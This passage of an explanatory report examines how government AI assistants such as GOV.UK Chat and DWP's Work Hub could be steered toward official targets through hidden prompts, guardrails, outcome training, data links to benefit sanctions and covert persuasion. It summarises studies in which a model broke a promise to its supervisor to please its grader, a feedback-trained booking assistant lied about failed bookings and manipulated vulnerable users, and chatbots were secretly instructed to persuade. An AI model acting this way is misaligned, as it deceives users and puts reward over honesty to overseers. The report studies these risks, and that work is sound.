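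Omissions are harder to find than slanted pages, because the assistant links only to pages it used. GOV.UK Chat has no access to ons.gov.uk, the website of the national statistics office. If the only figures on how many trainees found work were on that site, the assistant would leave them out of every answer about the course, even though nobody had decided to hide them.

### The system prompt

Steering through the system prompt takes one sentence, such as "Where relevant, remind jobseekers that places on the training course are available." Software teams normally store prompts in a system that records who made each edit and when, so an auditor with access could find such a sentence quickly.

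Outsiders don't have that access for GOV.UK Chat. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) records the team's decision to publish the program's logic but keep its prompts and some sensitive settings private. The private material is about 80 kilobytes, or roughly 13,000 words if it were all plain English. The team also planned to remove references to this material from the published edit history. The public program needs the private files to run, according to the Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat* page for developers, so an outsider can't run a copy and see what happens when a line changes.

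The team kept the prompts secret for two reasons. Its tests showed that an attacker who had them would have a significant advantage in making the system misbehave. The prompts also contain inflammatory language, as examples of what the assistant should avoid, which could embarrass the government if made public. These are good reasons to hide the security rules but weaker ones to hide an instruction on how to describe a benefit, and the decision covers all the prompts.

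Some of the prompt's contents are known in outline. It asks the model to ignore what it learned in training, which the model can't be relied on to do completely. The Government Digital Service team has also used "goal-oriented prompting", which generally means telling the model what its answer should achieve. A ministry with an enrolment target would most naturally put the target in that instruction. One of the team's engineering rules offers some reassurance, because it forbids special fixes for particular questions. Every change has to work across all of GOV.UK, so a line promoting a single course would break the rule. An assistant that serves one ministry would have less need for such a rule.

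### The guardrails

GOV.UK Chat's input guardrail looks for attempts to trick the system or extract its prompts. The output guardrail sends the draft answer back to a language model with a numbered list of rules, and the model returns the numbers of any rules the draft breaks. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026), the rules cover personal data, political rhetoric and advice on anything illegal, among other things. The rules' full wording is in the private files.

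In the employment service, a rule against "discouraging users from taking up support" could block an honest answer that the course is a poor choice for somebody who already has a forklift licence, even though the rule sounds harmless. The jobseeker would see a refusal or a vaguer answer and would not know which rule caused it. The operator could see from its logs that the rule had blocked hundreds of answers against the course and none in favour of it.

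Guardrails can also block legitimate answers by accident. The team added its output check in 2024, after testers got problematic answers that the team did not think better prompts could prevent. In the decision record, the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024), the team acknowledged that false alarms would limit what users could get from the assistant. Without the logs, it is therefore hard to tell whether a refusal was intended or accidental, as reporters found when America.gov answered questions about elections at some times but not others.

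GOV.UK Chat's output check probably works against steering. It filters out advice, so it should stop the assistant from recommending the course to anyone. But it would also stop the assistant from warning that the course was a bad idea, which an adviser serving only the citizen would sometimes do. The team blocked all 508 attempts to trick the system during the pilots, but this isn't evidence either way, because those attacks came from users and steering comes from the operator.

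### Training on outcomes

Training can introduce a target without any written instruction. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader (usually another program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score depends on enrolment, the model will come to favour answers that get people to enrol. The target then appears in the scoring rule and the training data, but not in the finished model's prompt.

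There is evidence that this kind of training can turn a model toward its grader more generally. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at several stages of one training run without safety training, to find out what the model would do if its grader rewarded something other than what its users wanted. Telling the model about such a conflict would not have worked well, because a capable model may suspect a test.

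They instead trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style of computer code while users prefer the opposite style. The second learned the reverse. The researchers then gave the copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the style. If the first copy used it in 90% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both the grader and users would show no gap, and one that sided with users would show a negative gap.

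The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the researchers set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against an invented European law, the gaps changed comparatively little. This suggests the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just better at absorbing the documents.

The longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. With those preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily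 on which behavior it had learned would score well. These results come from one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and the public never used these versions of o3.

An older experiment is closer to a citizen's conversation with a chatbot. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool kept failing. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

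In a therapy-like setting, the researchers made as few as 2% of the simulated users gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise these users from details about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. The researchers tried adding safety examples to the training and using another model to filter out bad conversations. Both methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The model was small even for 2024 and the users were simulated, so we can't tell from the results how often this would happen in a real service. But an operator who looked only at averages could miss the harm.

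Neither study applies directly to most government assistants, which follow instructions and do not learn from outcomes. The Government Digital Service states that GOV.UK Chat uses Anthropic's Claude as supplied, without further training by the service. Anthropic's own training was unrelated to British benefit claims. A supplied model might still tend to give answers that suit whatever measure it appears to be judged by. If so, mentioning an enrolment target in a system prompt, even as background, would be unwise because the model might act on it without being asked, though neither study tested this.

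Selection by people is a more immediate concern. A team that rewrites its prompt every month and keeps whichever version closes more claims is optimising the proxy, though much more slowly than a training run. The team could still truthfully say that it had never trained the model. GOV.UK Chat's team would struggle to select prompts this way because the assistant has no access to departments' records of who later claimed or stopped claiming, but an employment service already has those records.

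### Personal data

Suppose the employment service's system attached part of the claimant's record to each question, showing that they had been out of work for eight months, had a warehouse background, and had enrolled in an earlier course after a second reminder. A good adviser would use the warehouse background to suggest vacancies, but the reminder would be more useful to an assistant serving the enrolment target, because it suggests the claimant might enrol again if prompted repeatedly. To find this kind of steering, an investigator would need the list of data fields sent to the model and any agreement that lets departments share them.

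GOV.UK Chat has little personal information to draw on. It has no data sharing agreements, and the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice (2025) rules out access to anything people enter into other government services, such as a passport application. Software rejects questions that contain an email address, a phone number or a card number, but it checks for patterns of characters, so "I've been off work with depression since March" would presumably get through. The assistant also uses earlier messages as context for later answers, according to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), so something a person mentions early in a chat can affect a much later reply, which is usually what the person wants.

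A code from the user's government login links each person's chats, and the servers keep the conversations for 12 months even if the user clears them from the phone. Outsiders can read these rules but can't inspect the data. The rules may need revising because the privacy notice dates from the 2025 test and the app around the assistant is changing. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* roadmap includes letting people manage their benefits in the app and sending them personalised notifications. This would put a person's benefit account in the same app as GOV.UK Chat, though it doesn't give the assistant any of the data.

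### The order of options and default actions

An assistant that fills in forms can steer citizens by setting defaults and ordering options, without saying anything persuasive. Any user can take a screenshot of a default, so this steering is easier to notice than a line in a hidden prompt. But if the assistant orders the options differently for each person, one screenshot is weak evidence, and an investigator would need the logs of what each user saw.

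GOV.UK Chat does not yet carry out transactions. The Government Digital Service said in 2025 that it was exploring simple transactions, inspired by Diia.AI, a Ukrainian government assistant. Its roadmap for March 2027 includes "agentic answers", a more modest change in which the model would work in repeated steps to give better answers faster.

The team is also working on ways to pass users to a department's own staff or AI assistant. Anyone tracing a target would then have to check every entry point again, because the department would have its own prompts, tests and targets. GOV.UK Chat's transparency record would not cover them. The Government Digital Service wants the handover to feel seamless, so a jobseeker might not notice that the answers now come from the office that pays her benefits.

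## Check whether the conversation is linked to penalties or scores

If a librarian tells a jobseeker "You might want to think about the training course," it is a mild suggestion. The same words put more pressure on her when they come from the office that pays her benefits, because she has to guess what will happen if she ignores them. She may also tell that office less about herself than she would tell the librarian.

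Suppose jobseekers in the employment service example suspect that benefit staff read their conversations. More of them might enrol in the voluntary course to avoid looking unwilling, which could raise enrolment from 20% to 22% even if the assistant's answers stayed the same. The minister's monthly report would show the same rise if the assistant had made a good case for the course.

Reading the answers is therefore not enough. Four other questions need an answer:

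- Who can read the transcript? An engineer looking for faults matters less than an official who decides payments.
- Does the service know who the user is? An email address may be enough to match a chat to a benefit record.
- Can something the user types trigger a check? It could do so directly, through an alert to fraud staff, or indirectly, if chat data feed a model that picks claims for review.
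- What happens to someone who follows wrong advice? If the agency can still penalise them, the user pays for the assistant's mistakes.

### Britain's assistants for jobseekers

In January 2026 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, initially for jobseekers. According to Anthropic, it will give personalised career advice, help people find training, explain what support exists and direct them to the right service. It will also remember earlier conversations, but users will control what it remembers and can opt out. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* described it as entirely optional, with a pilot expected later in the year.

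Meanwhile the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's jobcentres, launched Work Hub, a website with a job search, a CV builder and an "AI work assistant" that also uses Anthropic's Claude models, according to DWP's *Work Hub privacy policy*. The Independent's *Starmer to unveil artificial intelligence plan to help jobseekers find work* (2026) reported in June that the government would try out an assistant online for about three months, probably this one. Officials hoped it would be a "jobcentre in your pocket".

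Public documents don't show whether Work Hub is the assistant announced in January or a separate project, so Anthropic's promises about memory and opting out may not cover it.

The government had planned to open a combined jobs and careers service in England in October 2026, according to its roadmap page *Jobs and careers service*. Late that month, a minister told the House of Lords that Work Hub was available to all working-age adults, whether or not they claim benefits. Her answer, in UK Parliament's *Employment Schemes* (2026), covers job searches, CVs and action plans but doesn't mention the AI assistant. It is therefore unclear from her answer whether the trial has ended.

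The Government Digital Service has also tried out a careers agent with people aged 16 to 24. Rodger explains in *Design patterns for AI-guided service journeys* that the agent first asks about the user's goals and constraints, then combines the replies with careers data to produce a step-by-step plan. One participant said it felt "completely personalised to me". An assistant can only personalise a plan like this if people are frank with it, which is risky for someone whose payments depend on how hard they are looking for work.

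### The sanctions beside the advice

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. About 8.4 million people were claiming it in January 2026, and 2.04 million of them could be sanctioned, meaning they could lose money for failing to meet work-related conditions (Webster 2026, *Benefit Sanctions Statistics*). DWP imposed 629,249 sanctions on 472,983 people in the year to October 2025. In the latest quarter it sanctioned 2.85% of those at risk each month, the highest rate since the pandemic.

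Public Law Project's *Sanctionable Failures* (2025) describes the sanctions procedure. A claimant accepts a list of commitments drawn up with a jobcentre adviser, called a work coach. If she misses an appointment or task, she should get seven days to explain. The work coach can accept certain reasons for a missed interview, and a separate decision-maker considers the rest. If the decision goes against her, she must ask DWP to review it before she can appeal to a tribunal.

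Most sanctioned adults lose their whole standard allowance, the basic part of the benefit, for as long as the sanction lasts. In an example on DWP's guidance page *Universal Credit sanctions*, Tom, who is 20, forgets to attend a training course that his work coach recommended. He goes to the next session three days later and gets a nine-day sanction. At the April 2026 rate for a single person under 25, that would cost him £99.90.

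A "recommended" course can be compulsory in practice. The guidance sets no penalty for ignoring a suggestion from an AI assistant. But a claimant who hears about the same course from her work coach and from DWP's assistant could easily think she can be penalised for ignoring either suggestion.

A transcript would be most useful as evidence that someone is not doing enough to find work. A first sanction for that lasts 28 days and costs a single person aged 25 or over £389.20. In *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026), Work Hub's designers describe sorting jobseekers by confidence and effort. The low end of the effort scale has the statement "I am doing very little." A good adviser needs to know this, but in the benefit system, saying it is close to admitting that you are not doing enough to find work.

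DWP attributes about 90% of sanctions to missing an interview or not taking part in one. A work coach can tell who failed to turn up without a transcript, so the official figures suggest that such evidence would rarely matter. But Webster thinks these figures are misleading, and suggests that staff may record missed interviews because they are easier to prove than other failures. A transcript could also undermine a claimant's excuse for missing an interview. If she had told the assistant that she forgot the appointment, a later explanation that her child was sick would look doubtful, even if both were true.

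Sanction decisions can also be wrong. The Public Law Project studied 119 sanctions with a law centre in Birmingham and Coventry. Of the 36 completed challenges that went beyond DWP's internal review, 31 ended in the claimant's favour. These claimants had expert help, so their cases aren't typical, but the charity thinks many would not have challenged the decision without that help.

### Can work coaches read the conversations?

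No published document shows that work coaches can read Work Hub conversations, and none clearly rules it out.

The privacy policy is somewhat reassuring. People can sign in through GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared login, which passes their email address to Work Hub. All other personal information comes from the user, so the assistant apparently doesn't start with a benefit record. DWP keeps "anonymised" records of chats and account activity for up to 24 months to check quality, prevent misuse and help people who report account problems, and says, "We do not use it for benefit claims."

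That sentence is useful but doesn't mention sanctions or work coaches. A work coach who checks whether someone has looked for work may not think of this as handling a benefit claim. The same policy also lets DWP use personal information "for any of our purposes", and DWP's *Personal information charter* lists detecting fraud and prosecuting benefit offences among those purposes. The specific promise about benefit claims ought to override the general permission, but DWP could easily remove the doubt.

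The word "anonymised" is also puzzling. If staff can use a chat record to help the person who reports a problem, somebody must be able to link it to them. Perhaps DWP removes names and email addresses but keeps an account code. That would protect users from someone casually browsing the records, but not from an official with access to the code.

In a March 2026 blog post, *Building a Modern Employment Service*, DWP said the new service would let it see the activities of people on Universal Credit and how they were meeting their commitments. This might mean only that a work coach sees that someone has made five job applications and finished a CV. DWP also promises that a person's "context and story" will follow them when they switch between channels, such as from the website to a jobcentre. That would save people from repeating themselves, but it could also let the work coach see the conversation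 itself.

There is also no public evidence that a chat can trigger a check. DWP is testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Nobody has reported that the model uses Work Hub conversations. However, the Government Digital Service says it will share GOV.UK Chat users' data where the law requires it, for example to prevent fraud.

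To determine whether conversations are linked to penalties or scores, an investigator would need the list of staff roles that can open a transcript, the instructions to work coaches, and the access logs.

### Who pays for wrong advice

In its *Work Hub terms of use*, DWP disclaims responsibility for "any outputs produced by this service" and warns that AI answers may be false or misleading and are not official advice. The service does not advise on benefits, so a jobseeker who wants to know whether she can safely turn down a job has to ask elsewhere.

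If the assistant nevertheless told her she could skip an appointment, she could give that as her reason for missing it. The law doesn't define a good reason, so a decision-maker might accept hers, but she couldn't count on it.

Telling the assistant something may not count as telling DWP, either. Claimants who can't meet a commitment must leave a note in their online Universal Credit journal or use the contact details their work coach gave them. Someone who types "I'm in hospital on Monday" into Work Hub may reasonably think she has told the department. If work coaches could read the chats, they might hold her message against her even though it didn't count as notice. The assistant could prevent this by telling her right then to use the journal.

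### Social credit in China

China's social credit system is a set of official schemes that record and reward or penalise the conduct of companies and people. It doesn't give every citizen a single score, though people outside China often imagine it does. Much of it is business regulation, such as records of tax offences or unsafe products. The best-known penalty for individuals is losing the right to buy plane and high-speed train tickets. This can happen to people on a court blacklist, who are able to obey a judgment, usually by paying a debt, but don't.

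Some local governments have scored residents. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, started people on 1,000 points, added points for conduct such as volunteering and deducted them for offences such as traffic violations. In December 2020 China's central government told authorities they needed a legal basis for recording and punishing conduct, and Rongcheng has since cut back its scheme.

In March 2025 the central leadership of the Communist Party and the government issued 23 guidelines on social credit. They call for common national rules and more record sharing, and they require penalties to have a legal basis. Another plan that year covered how people and companies can clear their records. Neither document creates a universal score. Common rules should restrain local officials who devise their own measures, but with more sharing, one office's mistake can also affect how other offices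 treat a person. The European Union has banned some kinds of social scoring with AI, but a blacklist can do serious harm without a score.

Local governments in China adopted language models quickly after DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. The next month Futian, a district of Shenzhen, announced 70 "AI employees" for tasks such as checking documents and sorting residents' requests. Other local governments have used DeepSeek or similar models to answer questions about services and to support the 12345 public hotlines. Many of these systems assist officials and don't interact with citizens, but they can still affect which complaints officials handle first.

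Services for the public must also follow national rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023. The rules openly set a political target by requiring generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbidding content that incites people to subvert state power. This wouldn't affect someone registering a birth, but a resident who asks whether officials lawfully took her land might get a cautious or incomplete answer, and she couldn't tell whether the law, the model's training or a filter caused it.

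The same rules create a link to enforcement, because a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity must keep records and report it to the authorities. No public evidence shows that any government assistant, in China or elsewhere, checks a citizen's social credit record before answering, or adds to that record because of a question. But Chinese agencies publish little about how their assistants work, so this lack of evidence is less reassuring than a published technical description would be.

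### Do records stop people from asking?

There is little direct evidence on whether fear of being recorded stops people from asking a government assistant about their rights. The trade website Freelance Informer has warned self-employed people that GOV.UK Chat links their questions to their identity. The warning is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that anyone has stopped asking. The assistant's logs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they contain only the questions people typed.

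The closest evidence is about claiming benefits. In a 2018 survey by the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, about one in seven adults in immigrant families said they or a relative had avoided a public benefit for fear of harming their chances of permanent residence. At the time, the government was proposing to count more benefits against applicants. Some of those who avoided benefits already had permanent residence or citizenship. If people react in the same way to chatbots, an agency could deter people from asking questions just by being vague about who reads them.

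### The case for linking data, and for keeping advice apart

Keeping every record separate would also hurt citizens. DWP shares data to check who qualifies for cheaper energy bills and free television licences, which can save people from filling in a form or lead them to help they didn't know about. An assistant with access to a claimant's earnings might flag an unclaimed benefit without her having to ask the right question.

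In Liverpool, government engineers will work with local councils from January 2027 to see whether combined records can help advisers identify earlier which people aged 16 to 24 need support. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026), the partners will agree privacy assessments before they use any personal data, and trained professionals will make the decisions. In December 2025 the work and pensions secretary said that existing sanction rules would apply to young people who decline support under the government's Youth Guarantee without good reason. Someone identified early could therefore be offered help that they can't freely refuse.

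These benefits mostly require giving data to the adviser, and they don't require the adviser to pass on what a person says to the people who impose penalties. For example, an assistant can use a claimant's work history to suggest vacancies without reporting that she sounded half-hearted about them. The strongest argument for separating advice from enforcement is that it preserves most of the benefits of linked data.

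Jobcentre practice gives the argument some support. In a DWP pilot of daily jobcentre meetings, researchers found that work coaches were sometimes reluctant to sanction people. Webster's own interpretation, which is plausible, is that this reluctance came from the good relationship that serious employment support depends on.

Bereaved families can use a service called Tell Us Once to report a death to several public bodies. DWP already keeps this information separate from its other records and uses it for nothing else. Careers advice is harder to keep separate, because a work coach who doesn't know about it may send a jobseeker on a course she has already ruled out for good reasons.

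The department also has a duty to protect public money. If a claimant tells the assistant about a job she has hidden from DWP, many taxpayers would expect somebody to act. A narrow exception for serious fraud could address this concern without letting work coaches see every conversation. Some lesser offences would go undetected, and nobody has measured whether franker conversations would make up for that.

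A compromise would be to let jobseekers choose whether to share their chats, but it is hard to choose freely when the person asking can stop your payments. DWP's earlier jobs website, Universal Jobmatch, had this problem. Jobcentre staff could not require claimants to give them access to their accounts, but a welfare adviser wrote in a forum thread, *privacy impact assessment for universal jobmatch*, that staff regularly told claimants they had to.

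## Estimate the effect on opinions and political acts

Even if no work coach can read the transcripts, a slanted answer can change what jobseekers think and do. The size of the change depends on how many people get the answer and how much it influences them. Suppose 30,000 of the employment service's 100,000 monthly users ask about training. Raising training enrolment among all users from 20% to 22% takes 2,000 extra enrolments, so the slanted answer would have to persuade one in fifteen of those who ask. If only 3,400 users asked, it would have to persuade more than half of them, which is hardly realistic.

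Messages usually differ more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, points out that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. Yet most experiments on AI persuasion measure only persuasiveness, because the researchers pay every participant to have the persuasive conversation. These experiments show how a slanted answer could affect someone who receives it, but an investigator still has to estimate how many people would receive it.

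### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both opinions and political acts. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with secret instructions in its system prompt. When a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to slip in a sentence or two about universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It argued against the user's prior view, at most once per conversation. The other users had the ordinary chatbot, but for 632 of them the final survey included a single conversation in which a chatbot openly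 argued against their view.

The researchers report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread, so that results on different scales can be compared. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether the government should pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, covert argument moved opinions by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The overall covert effect was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point effect taken alone could easily be zero.

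Low exposure partly explains this. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the covert group had encountered it. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never encountered basic income.

But limited exposure explains only a small part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised a user's chance of hearing the chatbot argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an estimated effect of about 0.068 on the people who heard the argument. Reaching everybody would therefore have doubled the effect, but only to about a fifth of the open conversation's. The rest of the gap comes from the covert persuasion being weaker. The covert remarks about basic income had a median length of 54 words per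 conversation, compared with 212 in the open one, and they came up while the user was busy with something else.

Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Timing may matter more than the number of arguments. Among people who had a suitable conversation within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099. The researchers looked at this group only afterwards, and its members differ from other users in how they use the chatbot, so the figure is only weak evidence that the effect fades quickly.

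### A hidden slant on a topic that users came to discuss

Velez and colleagues also ran a side experiment that more closely resembles using a government assistant. In July 2026, before the main experiment, they paid 4,423 users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was randomly assigned one of two hidden instructions for each user. One instruction asked for a balanced account of social media and mental health. The other told the chatbot to argue for the benefits, not to volunteer any harms, and to look for web sources that supported the benefits. The chatbot was not to reveal either instruction.

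| | Covert remarks in everyday use | Hidden slant on a set topic | One open argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Basic income | Social media and mental health | Basic income |
| How it came up | The chatbot waited for an opening | Researchers paid users to discuss it | The survey started the conversation |
| Comparison | Ordinary chatbot | Balanced chatbot | Chat about autumn |
| Effect at the time (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.36 |
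| Effect later | Not measured | 0.101 after three weeks; undetectable after nine | Not measured |

The hidden slant, which left out one side of the evidence, had about five times the effect of the covert remarks and nearly half that of the open argument. It mainly weakened the belief that social media harms people. Users also became less likely to think that scientists agree about the harm, and this change was still detectable eight weeks after the researchers removed the instruction. An employment service's assistant could change beliefs in the same way by describing what the course teaches and never mentioning how many trainees are still out of work.

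Caution is warranted because the researchers registered the main experiment in advance but not the side experiment, and about a third of the users did not answer the first survey. The side experiment also used a balanced conversation as its comparison, so it doesn't show how far opinions would have moved relative to no conversation. Still, it is the best available evidence on what a system prompt can do when it slants the subject people came to talk about.

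Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly to have much effect, which would be easier to notice and regulate. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose users mostly want help with recipes or emails, but less convincing for a service that people visit because of the thing its operator wants to promote.

The researchers also point to a commercial deterrent. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, so a company might lose customers. A jobseeker who gets the same feeling from an employment service's chatbot can telephone instead, but will still be dealing with the same service.

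### Opinions and acts

Enrolling in a course is an act, and people often approve of things they never do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether a chatbot could get people to act. They assigned each of 14,779 UK adults a real petition, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition or nuclear weapons. Each person then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model. The researchers had told the model to get people to sign without revealing this aim. A control group discussed something neutral instead, such as recycling. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

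The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in an experiment in September 2025. In March 2026, with newer models and instructions aimed more directly at action, the increase was 19.7 points.

The instructions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue worked well on opinions but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Having people plan when and how they would sign, a technique the Behavioural Insights Team's jobcentre trial also relied on, raised signing by 21.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the techniques raised it by 23.7.

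The team found no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. This is only limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because one experiment compared just 15 versions and the other eight, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the effects on signing were all fairly similar. But the finding about facts appeared in both experiments, so it would be unwise to use one outcome as a stand-in for the other. An employment service that surveyed jobseekers about the course could find their opinions unchanged and miss a large rise in enrolment.

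The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the petition, while the effects on opinions were concentrated among those who did not. This suggests that the employment service's assistant would mostly enrol people who were already thinking about training. Some of them would be glad of the push, but others might like the idea of training and still gain nothing from this particular course. The jobseeker who asks "Do I have to take this course?" doesn't sound keen, and a few minutes of argument might improve her opinion of it without getting her to enrol.

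Signing also takes a minute, whereas a course can take weeks. Trials on vaccination are a better guide to acts that require more effort.

### Why AI beat the debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with highly skilled human persuaders in experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than they did, and by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers.

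The researchers then gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the fundraisers' firm had collected money for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3p.

AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* describes experiments with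 almost 77,000 people in the UK in which the answers with the most facts were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate.

Government assistants mostly give short answers, so the slowed-down AI is the better comparison. That AI was no longer more persuasive than the debaters, but it still moved opinions by roughly ten points. Tying answers to official guidance should reduce invented claims, but not one-sided ones.

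When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original one. This is fairly reassuring about political opinions, which a government would need to last until an election, but less so about the course, because a jobseeker may already have enrolled by the time her enthusiasm fades.

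### Slanted answers to factual questions

People usually consult a government assistant for a fact rather than a debate. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Their University of Washington experiment gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot with a hidden liberal slant, a hidden conservative slant or no slant. Conversations averaged about five messages.

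In one task, people used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They used it much like a search engine, as Norwegians used Kommune-Kari, and about 81% of the opening questions asked what the topic was. The slant still influenced them. For example, Democrats who used the conservative version became more favourable to conservative policies than Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the conservative version did not become measurably more favourable to those policies, perhaps because many already supported them.

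In the other task, people acted as a mayor dividing a city's budget among four services, and showed the chatbot their draft. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot then moved an average of 5.7% of the budget away from education and gave veterans' services an extra 5.5%.

Just over half of the participants who used a slanted version noticed the bias. Noticing it made no detectable difference to how much it swayed them, but the experiment was too small to settle that point. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in what they emphasised, such as public safety in one version and fairness in another. Someone checking a government assistant for pushy language would miss this kind of slant.

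The neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually favour. An assistant can therefore shift opinions without being instructed to promote anything, so a ministry's "neutral" version may not be a reliable baseline. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and measured only immediate effects. Newer models could well be more persuasive, but they may also handle political topics more carefully.

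### Do the results carry over to governments?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a government's own assistant changes citizens' opinions or acts in this way. Any estimate has to come from the experiments above, and there are good arguments for expecting either a larger or a smaller effect than in those experiments.

The main argument for larger effects is that more users would be exposed to the steering. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes Portugal's gov.pt assistant, which helps people with more than 2,300 public services, from passports to pensions. Someone who asks it about retirement has already raised a subject on which the government may have a target. Velez and colleagues' chatbot depended on users raising a relevant subject, and many never did. From the first day, an instruction about training in the employment service's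 system prompt would affect everyone who asks about training.

However, visits are short. People who tried GOV.UK Chat before its launch asked roughly two questions each, and those in the earlier app pilot asked about four. The conversations about petitions averaged almost five exchanges, but the researchers paid people to take part. A citizen who wants to know which form to fill in can leave as soon as she has the answer, and questions such as when a tax return is due don't involve opinions that an assistant could change.

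A practical task does not always protect people, though. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the catalogue to promote, so about 20% of people would have picked a promoted book by chance. With an ordinary search page that listed promoted books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot instructed to push those books, 61.2% did. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 40.7%, but only about one person in seven reported noticing any bias.

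These people were choosing something for themselves, and they were not there for a debate either. But they had little reason to prefer one unfamiliar book to another, and a bad choice would have hardly mattered to them. The result probably applies best to a jobseeker who asks "Which course should I take?" and would accept any of several. It applies much less to someone deciding whether to give up weeks of her time.

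It is also unclear how much an official name adds to an assistant's influence. Its authority should make answers more persuasive, but many people distrust the government of the day. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models...*, introduced the same chatbot to 403 Americans as either an American or a Chinese company's product. People trusted the "Chinese" one less beforehand but changed their minds just as much. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it is politically biased. Neither experiment involved a government, but together they suggest that an official assistant would lose more influence if citizens thought it worked for the ruling party than if they were merely unfamiliar with its maker or cool towards it. A government therefore has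 a motive to hide any slant.

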